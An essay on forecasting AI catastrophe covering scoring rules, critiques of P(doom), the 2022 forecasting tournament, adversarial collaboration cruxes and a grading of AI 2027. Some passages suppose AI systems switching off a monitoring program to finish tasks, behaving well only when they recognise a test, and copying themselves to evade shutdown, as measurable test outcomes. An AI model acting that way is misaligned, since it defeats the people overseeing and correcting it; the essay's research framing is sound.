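Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of rain expects a Brier score of 0.09 from saying 10%, 0.10 from saying 0% and 0.25 from saying 50%.

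A single score, however, depends mostly on luck. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 10%, a forecaster who says 0.1% will, nine times out of ten, get a better score than one who says 10%. It takes many questions for the better forecaster to get a better average score.

Measuring calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, also requires many forecasts. Good calibration doesn't make someone a good forecaster. In a place where 7 of the 30 days in April are wet, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a 23% chance of rain every day that month, without knowing which days will be wet. The Brier score is a better measure because it also rewards forecasters for telling the wet days from the dry ones.

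A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to extinction. As the Cosmos Institute's essay points out, a superforecaster's 17% chance of a ceasefire is useful because the same person has said 17% about hundreds of other things, and roughly 17% of them happened. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) observes that forecasters have shown their skill on events with probabilities between perhaps 5% and 95%. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) notes that distant questions also give forecasters few chances to predict, check and improve.

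People could test forecasters on rare events, but it would take many questions. The arithmetic is the same as for safe years. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 299 unrelated events a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happens is just under 5%.

### When nobody is left to keep score

Suppose a group of forecasters agree to score their extinction forecasts in 2100. They or their successors can do so only if humanity survives, and then whoever gave the lowest probability will win. A forecaster who cares only about the final score should therefore say 0%, even if she believes the chance is 50%. The scoring rule is no longer proper, because if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to penalize her for saying 0%.

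This problem is unique to extinction. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could still look up who had predicted it. But with only one event to score, they would learn little about which forecasters were skilled and which were lucky.

A related problem is observer selection. Nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets with a 10% yearly chance of extinction and another 1,000 with a 0.1% chance. After 20 years, about 122 of the dangerous planets and 980 of the safer ones will still have inhabitants, and none of those inhabitants will find an extinction in their planet's history. If the people on the 122 dangerous planets estimate their danger from that record, they will think they are much safer than they are.

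Survival is evidence of safety, even though anyone who is around to look at the record will find that they have survived. A planet that still has people on it after 20 years is about eight times as likely to be one of the safer ones. Similarly, if 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss, he could never have observed the alternative, but he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to apply this reasoning to a single world whose danger nobody knows.

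Smaller disasters and near misses are more useful evidence, because most of them leave survivors who can record them. If a technology keeps causing accidents that nearly become catastrophes, it is probably dangerous even if it has never caused a catastrophe.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes the public a justification, and that these estimates can't provide one. They don't object to such forecasts for research or private use.

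A forecaster can first look to past experience to justify a probability. Car insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of a reference class, a group of similar drivers. The choice of group might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can accept. For extinction from AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

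A good theory could make up for the lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would fill the sky with dust and destroy agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

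That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Survival until 2100 would also do little to show which median was better, since it would favour the superforecasters' over the experts' by only 1.03 to one.

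### Could a track record expose inflated estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could show that a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it. The second does the same unless it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the better Brier score.

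These figures are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the gap between their scores comes from one happening to get easier questions. If both answered the same questions, they would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either score, still over 250 times as many as the 380 in the Good Judgment Project. But only about 1,000 of the 100,000 would concern such rare events, and a tester could ask only about those. So exaggeration of rare dangers is hard to detect but possible, though they claim it is undetectable. Their better point is that a forecaster who was accurate about a thousand other rare events might still be wrong about AI.

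They suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This seems plausible, though nobody knows how large the effect is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give a weaker reason. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of the range. But someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, which is in the middle of the range rather than at the top. That is also the right answer, because the event would happen in about 0.5% of a large number of such cases. In any case, nobody would be left to impose the penalty after an extinction,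 so a forecaster of extinction who responded to the scores would have a reason to go too low.

### Popper on predicting history

Popper had a more general argument against predicting humanity's future, which *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* quotes from his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by rational methods how scientific knowledge will grow, since we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

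The argument has some force when a forecast depends on a discovery. In 1900, anyone who could have described penicillin and how to make it would already have discovered it. Forecasts about AI depend on discoveries nobody has made, including how to make AI more powerful and how to keep it under control.

Popper thought that social scientists could still test their theories by predicting what would happen under certain conditions. His argument therefore applies to unconditional forecasts, such as that AI will destroy humanity by 2050, but not to conditional claims such as "if a company trains a model in this way, the model will try to deceive the people testing it".

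The essay gives several replies by Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He points out that climate scientists make forecasts for 2100, and says that forecasting dangerous AI is harder but not a different kind of problem. He also says that economic and technological development is unpredictable in Popper's sense, but that nobody concludes we should do nothing about it.

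The essay answers that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which can stop, as a child's growth does. The difference is real, but the essay overstates it. Climate scientists can use physical laws to work out how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause, but not how much people will emit in 2080, which depends partly on what engineers invent before then. So a forecast of the actual temperature in 2100 also relies on trends and guesses about future knowledge.

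Popper's premise also doesn't show that the effects of new knowledge are unpredictable. People can sometimes predict how well a technology will perform without knowing how engineers will achieve it. The Cosmos Institute's essay, which is critical of P(doom), gives the example of researchers who bet correctly on scaling laws, the observed regularities that relate an AI model's performance to its size and training.

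The argument also counts against confident optimism. If nobody can predict what people will discover, nobody can rule out a lethal discovery. The essay on longtermism calls it "completely nonsensical" to predict the arrival within 50 years of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. Popper's argument might show that this prediction lacks a rational basis, but not that it is false.

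### What follows if nobody knows the probability

A government still has to decide what to do. Suppose it could delay a dangerous model for a year at a cost of $50 billion, and that the catastrophe it fears would cost $10 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing the catastrophe. A government that refuses because nobody knows the probability acts as if it were confident the chance was below 0.5%, even though it never states a number. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, makes a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). He says that people who make decisions about complex problems already rely on forecasts, whether or not they notice.

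The Cosmos Institute's essay replies that governments prepare for pandemics without first agreeing on the probability of the next one. They can pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and spend more as warning signs appear. This is good advice, but governments still have to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $100 billion, and which warning signs justify spending more. These choices imply at least a rough range of probabilities, which critics can dispute if the government writes it down.

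Waiting for a better estimate is also a decision. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* warns of the "delay fallacy", in which leaders postpone a decision because they will know more later, even though the danger may be much easier to prevent now. It warns equally about forecasts that give a low probability, because people may behave as if there were no danger and take more risks.

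A government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the chance of catastrophe, which can't be worked out from P(doom) alone. A year's delay is a waste of money if the chance of extinction is 10% either way, but it may be well worth the money if it would cut the chance from 1% to 0.1%. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay adds that it isn't clear what people who give a P(doom) assume others will do about the danger. Companies already try to make their products controllable, so there is no obvious "no precautions" case to compare with.

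The argument from implied numbers also stops working when the numbers are too small to judge. Some people count every life that might ever exist among the losses from extinction. The loss is then so large that a one in a trillion chance of preventing it could justify almost any sacrifice, and nobody can tell a one in a trillion chance from a one in a quadrillion chance. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God rational. They are right that governments shouldn't make policy this way. But the 0.5% in the delay example is much larger than one in a trillion, and reasonable people can argue about whether the true figure is above or below it.

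Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, so they examine why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which analyzes whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, asks critics of the same tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes to explain why those forecasts shouldn't be the default. It treats the forecasts as the best available, though not necessarily correct.

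It makes sense to demand more evidence for a burdensome restriction than for an easy precaution. But unreliable estimates could be wrong in either direction, and people a company puts at risk can also demand a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the danger is negligible. Another reader of their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the danger is high. The same reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction from AI, but then say that restricting AI development is likely to increase it.

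## Deriving near-term ranges from a catastrophe forecast

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in the ordinary way, but the theory behind it may also predict things that people can observe within a few years. Someone who thinks AI will escape human control in the 2030s presumably expects to see something unusual before then. If she says what it is and how much of it to expect, observations can show that she is wrong while there is still time to act on the result.

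Anthropic did not derive near-term ranges when it predicted that what it calls powerful AI would exist by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but would have liked a more precise one with intermediate predictions. Redwood estimates about a 6% chance that the prediction comes true, and works out how AI progress up to 2027 would have to go for it to be likely. Intermediate predictions are more useful when the forecaster derives them herself, because she can disown those a critic derived for her.

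### From a causal story to a number

In his 1990 article on research summaries, Meehl wrote that to derive a prediction from a theory, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions, the assumption that nothing else interferes, and a description of the conditions.

theory + auxiliary assumptions + no interference + conditions → if O₁, then O₂

Here O₁ and O₂ are observable. The prediction is risky only if O₂ is improbable given O₁ for anyone who doesn't hold the theory.

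Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%. She first writes down the causal story behind her forecast. In her story, companies train AI systems to finish long tasks, and the training rewards whatever gets a task finished, so the systems learn to get round obstacles. Human oversight is sometimes an obstacle, and a capable enough system will eventually get round all of it. Most of this story is about the distant future, but the part about learning to get round obstacles should have effects soon.

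She then needs a quantity that someone can measure by a certain date. Suppose testers have 1,000 tasks that a model can finish only by switching off a program that monitors it. If it leaves the monitor on, it has to stop and report the problem. She predicts that the most capable model on sale at the end of 2028 will switch off the monitor in 20 to 40% of the tasks. She makes auxiliary assumptions, including that the model won't recognise the test and behave well as a result, and that its developer hasn't trained it on these tasks.

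Next, she and a rival agree on the Spielraum. By definition it runs from 0 to 100%, so her tolerated interval takes up a fifth of it. The rival may object that no company would sell a model that switched off its monitor more than half the time. If she accepts this, the Spielraum shrinks to 0 to 50% and her interval takes up two fifths. The rival should also announce his own range. If he predicts 0 to 5%, no result can fit both predictions, but if he predicts 0 to 30%, any result between 20 and 30% will fit both and so can't decide between them.

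Near-term ranges also need resolution criteria that specify who will run the tests, on which version of the model, how many attempts it gets, and what counts as switching off the monitor. The criteria should also cover what happens if nobody runs the tests or if the testers change them. Researchers often have to replace AI tests because models improve so quickly.

### What a miss should change

Finally, the forecaster should say how a hit or a miss would change her estimate of catastrophe. Her answers have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she thinks her range has a 60% chance of being right, and that a hit would raise her estimate from 20% to 24%. A miss must then lower it to 14%, because the average of the two, weighted by their chances, has to equal her present estimate:

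0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 14% = 20%

If she says a hit would raise her estimate to 30%, a miss must lower it to 5%. Anyone who says a hit would raise their estimate but a miss would leave it unchanged either hasn't thought it through or should already have the higher estimate.

How much a miss should lower a theory's probability also depends on how likely the auxiliary assumptions are to hold. Suppose a theory has a 50% chance of being true. If the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, a hit is certain. Otherwise, a hit has a 20% chance. If the assumptions are 90% likely to hold, a miss lowers the theory's probability to 9%. If they are only 50% likely to hold, a miss lowers it to 33%.

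If two independent assumptions are each 70% likely to hold, the chance that both hold is only about 50%. Meehl thought that in the softer parts of psychology, each auxiliary assumption was often nearly as doubtful as the theory itself. He also warned that theorists rely on "obvious" steps they never write down, and that the looser the derivation, the less a failed prediction counts against the theory.

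Our forecaster can reduce this problem by testing her assumptions separately. For example, if researchers find beforehand that the model can't distinguish these tests from real work, she can't explain a failed prediction by saying that the model behaved well because it was being observed.

### Logical distance

Meehl used the phrase "logical distance" for the gap between an observed result and the theory it is meant to support. A psychologist might, for example, test a theory about the causes of anxiety by checking whether two groups differ on a questionnaire. Many other theories also imply that the groups will differ, so finding the difference only weakly supports this one.

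The distance can be much greater in an argument about AI. Suppose a model scores 90% on a programming test. To forecast a catastrophe from that score, one has to argue that the model can do real programming, not just test questions, that it can therefore do AI research, that AI research done by machines will speed up enormously, that the resulting systems will have aims nobody intended, and that people will fail to stop them. Many experts accept the first claim and reject the last.

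A test result supports a forecast of catastrophe only if the result was more likely under the theory that predicts catastrophe than under rival theories. If a pessimist and an optimist both gave an AI model a 95% chance of scoring 90% on a test, that score is no reason to prefer either one's theory of what AI will do to humanity, though both may deserve credit for understanding AI progress better than the public did.

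### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest attempt so far to collect short-term and long-term forecasts from the same people. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. They forecast alone and in teams, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

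The organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts. For questions about years after 2030, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other superforecasters and experts will say. This removes the incentive to answer 0% because a wrong answer would never be penalised. The drawback is that it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions.

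The superforecasters who did best under this rule gave a median 0.088% chance of extinction from AI, even lower than the median for all superforecasters. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so the lower figure may not mean that better judges are less worried.

The participants also estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2030. The median was 0.02% for the experts and 0.0001% for the superforecasters. Both figures are so low that survival until 2030 will be almost no evidence for one over the other.

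Questions about AI progress were a much better test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Several were about AI, including four about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. Three asked what score the best model would get on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

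| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. If the questions were independent, multiplying the ratios in the last column would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one. They weren't independent, because a general improvement in language models raises all the scores together. If the four were effectively a single question, the results would favour the experts by only between two to one and four to one.

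The experts may have been right about AI progress only because they expected all technology to move fast, so their success there is weak evidence that they are also right about extinction. They also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and there the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

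Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of any long-term danger. A correlation would have given us some reason to trust the long-term estimates of the most accurate forecasters.

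More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. The criterion is easy to apply and avoids arguing over definitions, but it partly tests what Bostrom is willing to say.

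The Institute also announced a panel that would repeatedly ask experts about AI progress. Unlike a one-time tournament, a panel can show whether people change their minds about catastrophe after their short-term forecasts fail.

### Sceptics and worriers look for a test

Researchers can ask people what would change their minds, instead of waiting to see which short-term results go with which long-term views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would bring them closer, held in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had taken part in the tournament and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who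 knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of them.

Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other. This time the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Participants argued online and met in pairs for video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments fairly well.

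After the discussions, the sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions caused little of even this small movement. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new government and public attention to AI.

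The main task was to find "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas. They made quick forecasts on 33, spending about ten minutes on each, and studied four in depth. For each one, participants gave the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe after a "no", since the chances of catastrophe after "yes" and "no", weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the person's present estimate.

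The table gives the median answers to four of the questions. In the last two columns, the first figure is the chance of catastrophe after a "yes" and the second is the chance after a "no".

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Chance of "yes", concerned | Chance of "yes", sceptics | Catastrophe, concerned | Catastrophe, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI reach a milestone in coding? | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
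| Does the US economy grow by at least 4% a year on average? | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Do testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Do three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe? | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Both sides expected the coding milestone, so reaching it would be almost no evidence of which side understands AI better. It would worry the concerned group a little more and would not change the sceptics' views, so the two groups would disagree slightly more.

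The growth question shows the effect of logical distance more clearly. The concerned group thought rapid growth two and a half times as likely as the sceptics did, so rapid growth would suggest that the concerned group understood the economy better. Yet the median person on either side wouldn't change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the danger from AI, and some pointed out that America had grown this fast before.

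The third question was the best crux, though answering it would do little to close the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the figures for a typical pair, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| Testers' finding by 2030 | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
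| AI has these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| AI doesn't have them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the first outcome a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into about 22%. With that weighting, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, 1 point smaller than before. The study reports 21.48 points, apparently because it applied a percentage from a logarithmic measure of disagreement to the gap in points. Blake and Yael would move closer only if the dangerous abilities did not appear, because Yael would become less worried. If AI did have them, Yael's worry would increase much more than Blake's.

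This result is easy to overstate. Sceptics who start at 0.1% can't expect large changes without contradicting themselves. To give even a 10% chance of rising to 1%, they would have to expect to fall to 0% the rest of the time. Measuring the gap in percentage points also hides most of the change in the sceptics' estimates. If testers found these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, which hardly reduces a gap of 25 points. But the concerned group's odds would fall from about 330 times the sceptics' odds to about 33 times.

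The participants considered one question at a time, and several surprises together might have changed their forecasts much more. Most forecasts were hasty, and 22 people chosen because they disagreed don't represent everyone with a view on AI. The sceptics might also have found reasons to discount a "yes". One objected that the answer for the three abilities could be "Yes, but only barely", and that the finding would lead people to strengthen their safeguards.

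Each side's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from a rise in superforecasters' estimates, and the concerned group from a fall in safety researchers' estimates. This is reasonable, since experts may notice evidence that nobody thought to ask about in 2023. But these questions are poor tests of a theory about AI because they don't specify what evidence would persuade the experts.

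### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027. In the scenario, AI takes over coding, then the rest of AI research, and becomes superintelligent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the worldview behind the scenario, in which automated research leads to a surge in AI's abilities and so to a range of dangers for humanity. Unlike most stories of this kind, the scenario includes many dated numbers.

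The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the numbers for 2025 with what happened. The group estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, based on an average over categories such as revenue and computing power. The 15 individual predictions had a higher average, 75%, and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power, which the group thought shouldn't count for so much.

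The grade also depends on which version of a prediction the group compares with reality. One prediction was about the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasters' own model but only 0.66 times the pace of a graph they had published, which contained an error. They also had to adjust for a change in the tests, and they expect this length to become harder to measure as AI improves.

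Another prediction was about how much AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters now believe they overestimated this speed-up when they wrote the scenario. Their estimate for late 2025 was therefore close to their old estimate for early 2025, so little seemed to have changed. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh. The disagreement matters because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later forecast, ranks coding speed-up above the other measures for predicting when AI will automate coding.

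SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models try to fix real software problems, is a good case for Meehl's index. The best score was 72% when the forecasters began, and they predicted 85% by mid-2025. The actual score was 74.5%.

The Spielraum could run from 0 to 100%, the lowest and highest possible scores. The forecast missed by 10.5 points, or 10.5% of this range. It was a single value, so its intolerance is 1 and its index is 0.895. But the best score so far can't fall, and everyone knew it was already 72%, so a Spielraum from 72 to 100% is also defensible. The miss is then 37.5% of the range, and the index is 0.625.

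The table compares the forecast with two simple guesses, the midpoint of the Spielraum and no change from 72%. It also gives the repaired score, on which a blind guess averages 0.5. For the no-change guess with the narrow Spielraum, the repaired score equals the index, 1 − 2.5/28. This is because 72% is the lower limit of the Spielraum, so only the 2.5 points just above it are at least as close to 72% as the outcome was.

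| Prediction | Index, 0–100% | Index, 72–100% | Repaired score, 0–100% | Repaired score, 72–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: 85% | 0.895 | 0.625 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Midpoint: 50% or 86% | 0.755 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| No change: 72% | 0.975 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The forecast looks good with the wide Spielraum, but with the narrow one, which better reflects what people knew in April 2025, its repaired score is worse than the average for a blind guess. Predicting no change beats the forecast with either Spielraum, just as it beat individual forecasters in the tournament. That rule would have looked worse later, since the best score reached 81% by the end of the year.

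The forecasters did much better on revenue. They predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. This was a real success, since respondents to a separate forecasting survey that year expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they did. But someone who thinks AI will be profitable and harmless could also have predicted $18 billion.

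After grading its predictions, the AI Futures Project said that if progress continues at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's rapid rise to superintelligence will happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These corrections change only the date. The grading gave the group no reason to change its view of how dangerous a superintelligent AI would be, because none of the quantities it graded measured that.

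### Ranges that are too narrow

*AI 2027* gave single values, which are almost certain to be at least slightly wrong. A forecaster who gives a range instead has to decide how wide to make it, and people tend to make their ranges too narrow. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) complained that people prefer claims like "AIs can never reason" to claims that someone could refute, such as the claim that AI will never beat a human at Go. He asked his readers roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers gave a probability for half of the questions and, for the other half, a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

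A few months later, Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, showed that many of these ranges had to be wrong, before anyone knew the answers. One question was what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. A reader who answered "0 to 100%" would have been certain to be right.

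Carlini found signs of overconfidence on every question. A single question couldn't prove that people are overconfident, because if everybody gave the same sensible 90% range, they would all be wrong one time in ten. But a well-calibrated group couldn't keep giving ranges of which at least half were bound to miss. Carlini's readers chose to take part and may not be typical, though one might expect people who enjoy forecasting to be better at it than most.

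Meehl's index would encourage this mistake, because it penalizes misses so lightly. Statisticians have a better rule for 90% ranges, which is proper, like the Brier score. It adds the width of the range to 20 times the size of any miss, and lower scores are better. Suppose one reader answers 85 to 95%, another answers 40 to 100%, and the AI beats 99% of the contestants. The first reader's range misses by 4 points and scores 10 + 20 × 4 = 90, while the second reader's range contains the result and scores 60.

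If forecasters testing a theory of catastrophe make their ranges wide enough to reflect their uncertainty, the ranges of pessimists and optimists will often overlap, and many results will fit both. Each side should then say how likely it thinks the different parts of the range are, so that a result in the overlap can still favour whichever side thought it more likely.

### Pace and danger

Most near-term quantities derived so far measure how fast AI is improving, which was not the main disagreement in the adversarial collaboration. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

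Suppose that only AI this powerful could cause the catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is then the chance that such AI arrives by 2100, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe in time. Dividing each group's final estimate by its chance of powerful AI gives the second factor, which is about 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. So if both groups became certain that powerful AI would arrive this century, the concerned group's estimate would rise only from 20% to 23%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to 0.13%. (Medians don't combine exactly like this, but the error is small beside the gap.)

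The date of arrival matters more, because an early arrival leaves more time for something to go wrong before 2100. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group expected it in 2045. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. These outcomes included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction.

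Hadshar reports a survey after the 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters and experts how their estimates of extinction by 2100 would change if artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed by 2070. The superforecasters' median would rise from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Evidence of rapid progress toward AGI should therefore raise superforecasters' estimates. But if both groups knew that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median would still be six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

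To test the rest of the disagreement, forecasters need predictions about how AI systems behave when they have a chance to escape control, and about how quickly companies and governments respond when they do. The invented test with the monitoring program and the question about an AI copying itself and evading shutdown are both of this kind. Some of the disagreement would remain after such tests, because many sceptics thought that killing every human would be extremely hard even for a very capable AI trying to do it, and no experiment can test that.

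## When the predicted disaster does not come

When a predicted disaster fails to arrive, the forecaster can give up the theory behind the forecast, or keep the theory and blame something else. Scientists often keep the theory and are sometimes right to, even though it looks like cheating. Meehl tried to work out when keeping it is justified. Old forecasts are a good test of his answer, because most of their dates have passed.

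### What a failed prediction refutes

A failed prediction shows that the theory or something else used to derive the prediction is false, but it doesn't show which. Besides the theory, *Appraising and Amending Theories* lists auxiliary assumptions about the subject matter and the instruments, an all-else-equal clause that excludes other systematic influences, and the stated conditions of the experiment.

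In his 1990 article on research summaries, Meehl imagined testing a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells some students that they failed an exam, asks them to make up stories about pictures, and scores the stories for signs of wanting company. If the predicted difference doesn't appear, the theory may be wrong. But the stories may also be a poor measure of wanting company, or the bad news may not have made the students anxious. A top student might be furious about an obvious clerical error, while a weak one might have expected to fail. An assistant who likes the theory might also cut some stories short without meaning to.

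The assumptions about the stories and the bad news are so doubtful that a psychologist who blames one of them for a failed prediction may well be right. Someone who forecasts a catastrophe decades ahead can blame even more things, because the all-else-equal clause covers everything that governments, inventors and markets might do in the meantime.

### When a theory deserves a defence

The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished a theory's hard core from the "protective belt" of assumptions around it. When a prediction fails, the theory's supporters keep the core and change something in the belt, which Meehl called a Lakatosian defence. They can reject the observation, doubt the instrument, deny that all else was equal, or change an auxiliary assumption about the subject. As a last resort, they can give up a minor part of the theory. Meehl didn't think anyone had clear rules for choosing between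 these moves.

Meehl thought a theory was worth defending after a failed prediction only if it had "money in the bank" from earlier risky predictions that had succeeded, and if its supporters were not accumulating excuses.

Newton's theory of gravity already had a strong record of successful predictions in the early nineteenth century, when astronomers found Uranus straying from its predicted path. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and dropped the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where such a planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot. A random guess along the band of sky where planets travel would come that close about once in 180 tries.

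Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. Vulcan was still a respectable amendment, because astronomers could look for it. If Le Verrier had added that Vulcan was too faint for any telescope, he would only have been protecting Newton's theory.

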